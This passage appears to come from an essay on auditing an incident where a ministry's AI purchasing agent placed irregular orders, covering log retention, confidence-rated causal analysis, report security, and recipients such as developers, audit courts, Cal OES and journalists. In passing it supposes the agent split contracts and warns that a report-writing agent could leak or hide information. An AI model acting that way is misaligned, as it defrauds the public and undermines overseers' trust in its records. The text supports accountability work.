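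Differences between the columns give each inquiry something to investigate. Whoever examines the agent looks into the unexpected helper, and the other inquiry looks into the deputy head's session. If the columns match, the ministry probably gave the agent too much freedom from the start.

The report should also list everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the sources of outside data, and the trust relationships between parts of the system. Older entries may be gone, because EU law only requires certain logs to be kept for six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum may be too short for a problem that develops gradually.

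Their list has no place for competing explanations, although they observe that the people involved may give different accounts of events. The auditor should add one line for who acted and another for why, each with a level of confidence, as Lemieux and Abouzeid do in their own records. A form that offers only "AI failure" or "human misconduct" would make the auditor choose a cause before anyone has established it. It would also help to state how many orders the agent handled properly, since four bad orders out of 40 and four out of 4,000 call for different responses.

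A detailed report can itself cause harm. The experts' list includes the authentication tokens the agent used, so the auditor should revoke them before anyone sends the report. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might cause an incident just to make the victim disclose secrets, and that an agent used to write reports could leak or hide information. A person should therefore write the report, keep the full version under seal, and prepare a shorter version for wider use.

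### Developers, audit courts and journalists

The auditor should send the technical part of the report to the developer, which can replay the orders, search for the same fault among other customers and correct the model. However, the developer also has a reason to blame the ministry's set-up, and it can do nothing about a corrupt official. The auditor should include the inputs and the version number, ask for a dated reply, and leave out the names of suspects.

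In many countries an audit court, a public body that checks government spending, is better placed to hold the complete file. It can usually demand records from several ministries and compare them. But it may have nobody who can test a model, and in a badly corrupt state its members may owe their jobs to the people under investigation. Keeping a second copy with a body those people don't control, perhaps a foreign audit office or a university, makes the file harder to suppress.

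Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in confidence to California's emergency office, Cal OES, through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. It also exempts developers' reports from public records requests and limits the office's annual summary, due from January 2027, to anonymised totals. A ministry abroad is therefore unlikely to learn from that summary that its own model splits contracts.

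Journalists become important when the official recipients are compromised or silent. They can't compel anyone to hand over a log, but they can find suppliers and former staff who will talk, and publicity makes it harder to close an inquiry quietly. However, coverage also lets suspects learn what investigators have, and reporters may prefer a story about AI stealing public money to one in which the cause is unknown. The auditor should go to the press only after the copies are safe, and should give reporters the evidence about the officials along with the evidence about the agent.

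The person who takes that risk may have little protection. SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against employees who handle safety risks, and Newsom's panel would extend existing protections to contractors and former employees. Neither would protect a clerk in a foreign ministry who copied the purchasing files, so the auditor should keep the clerk's name out of every version of the report.
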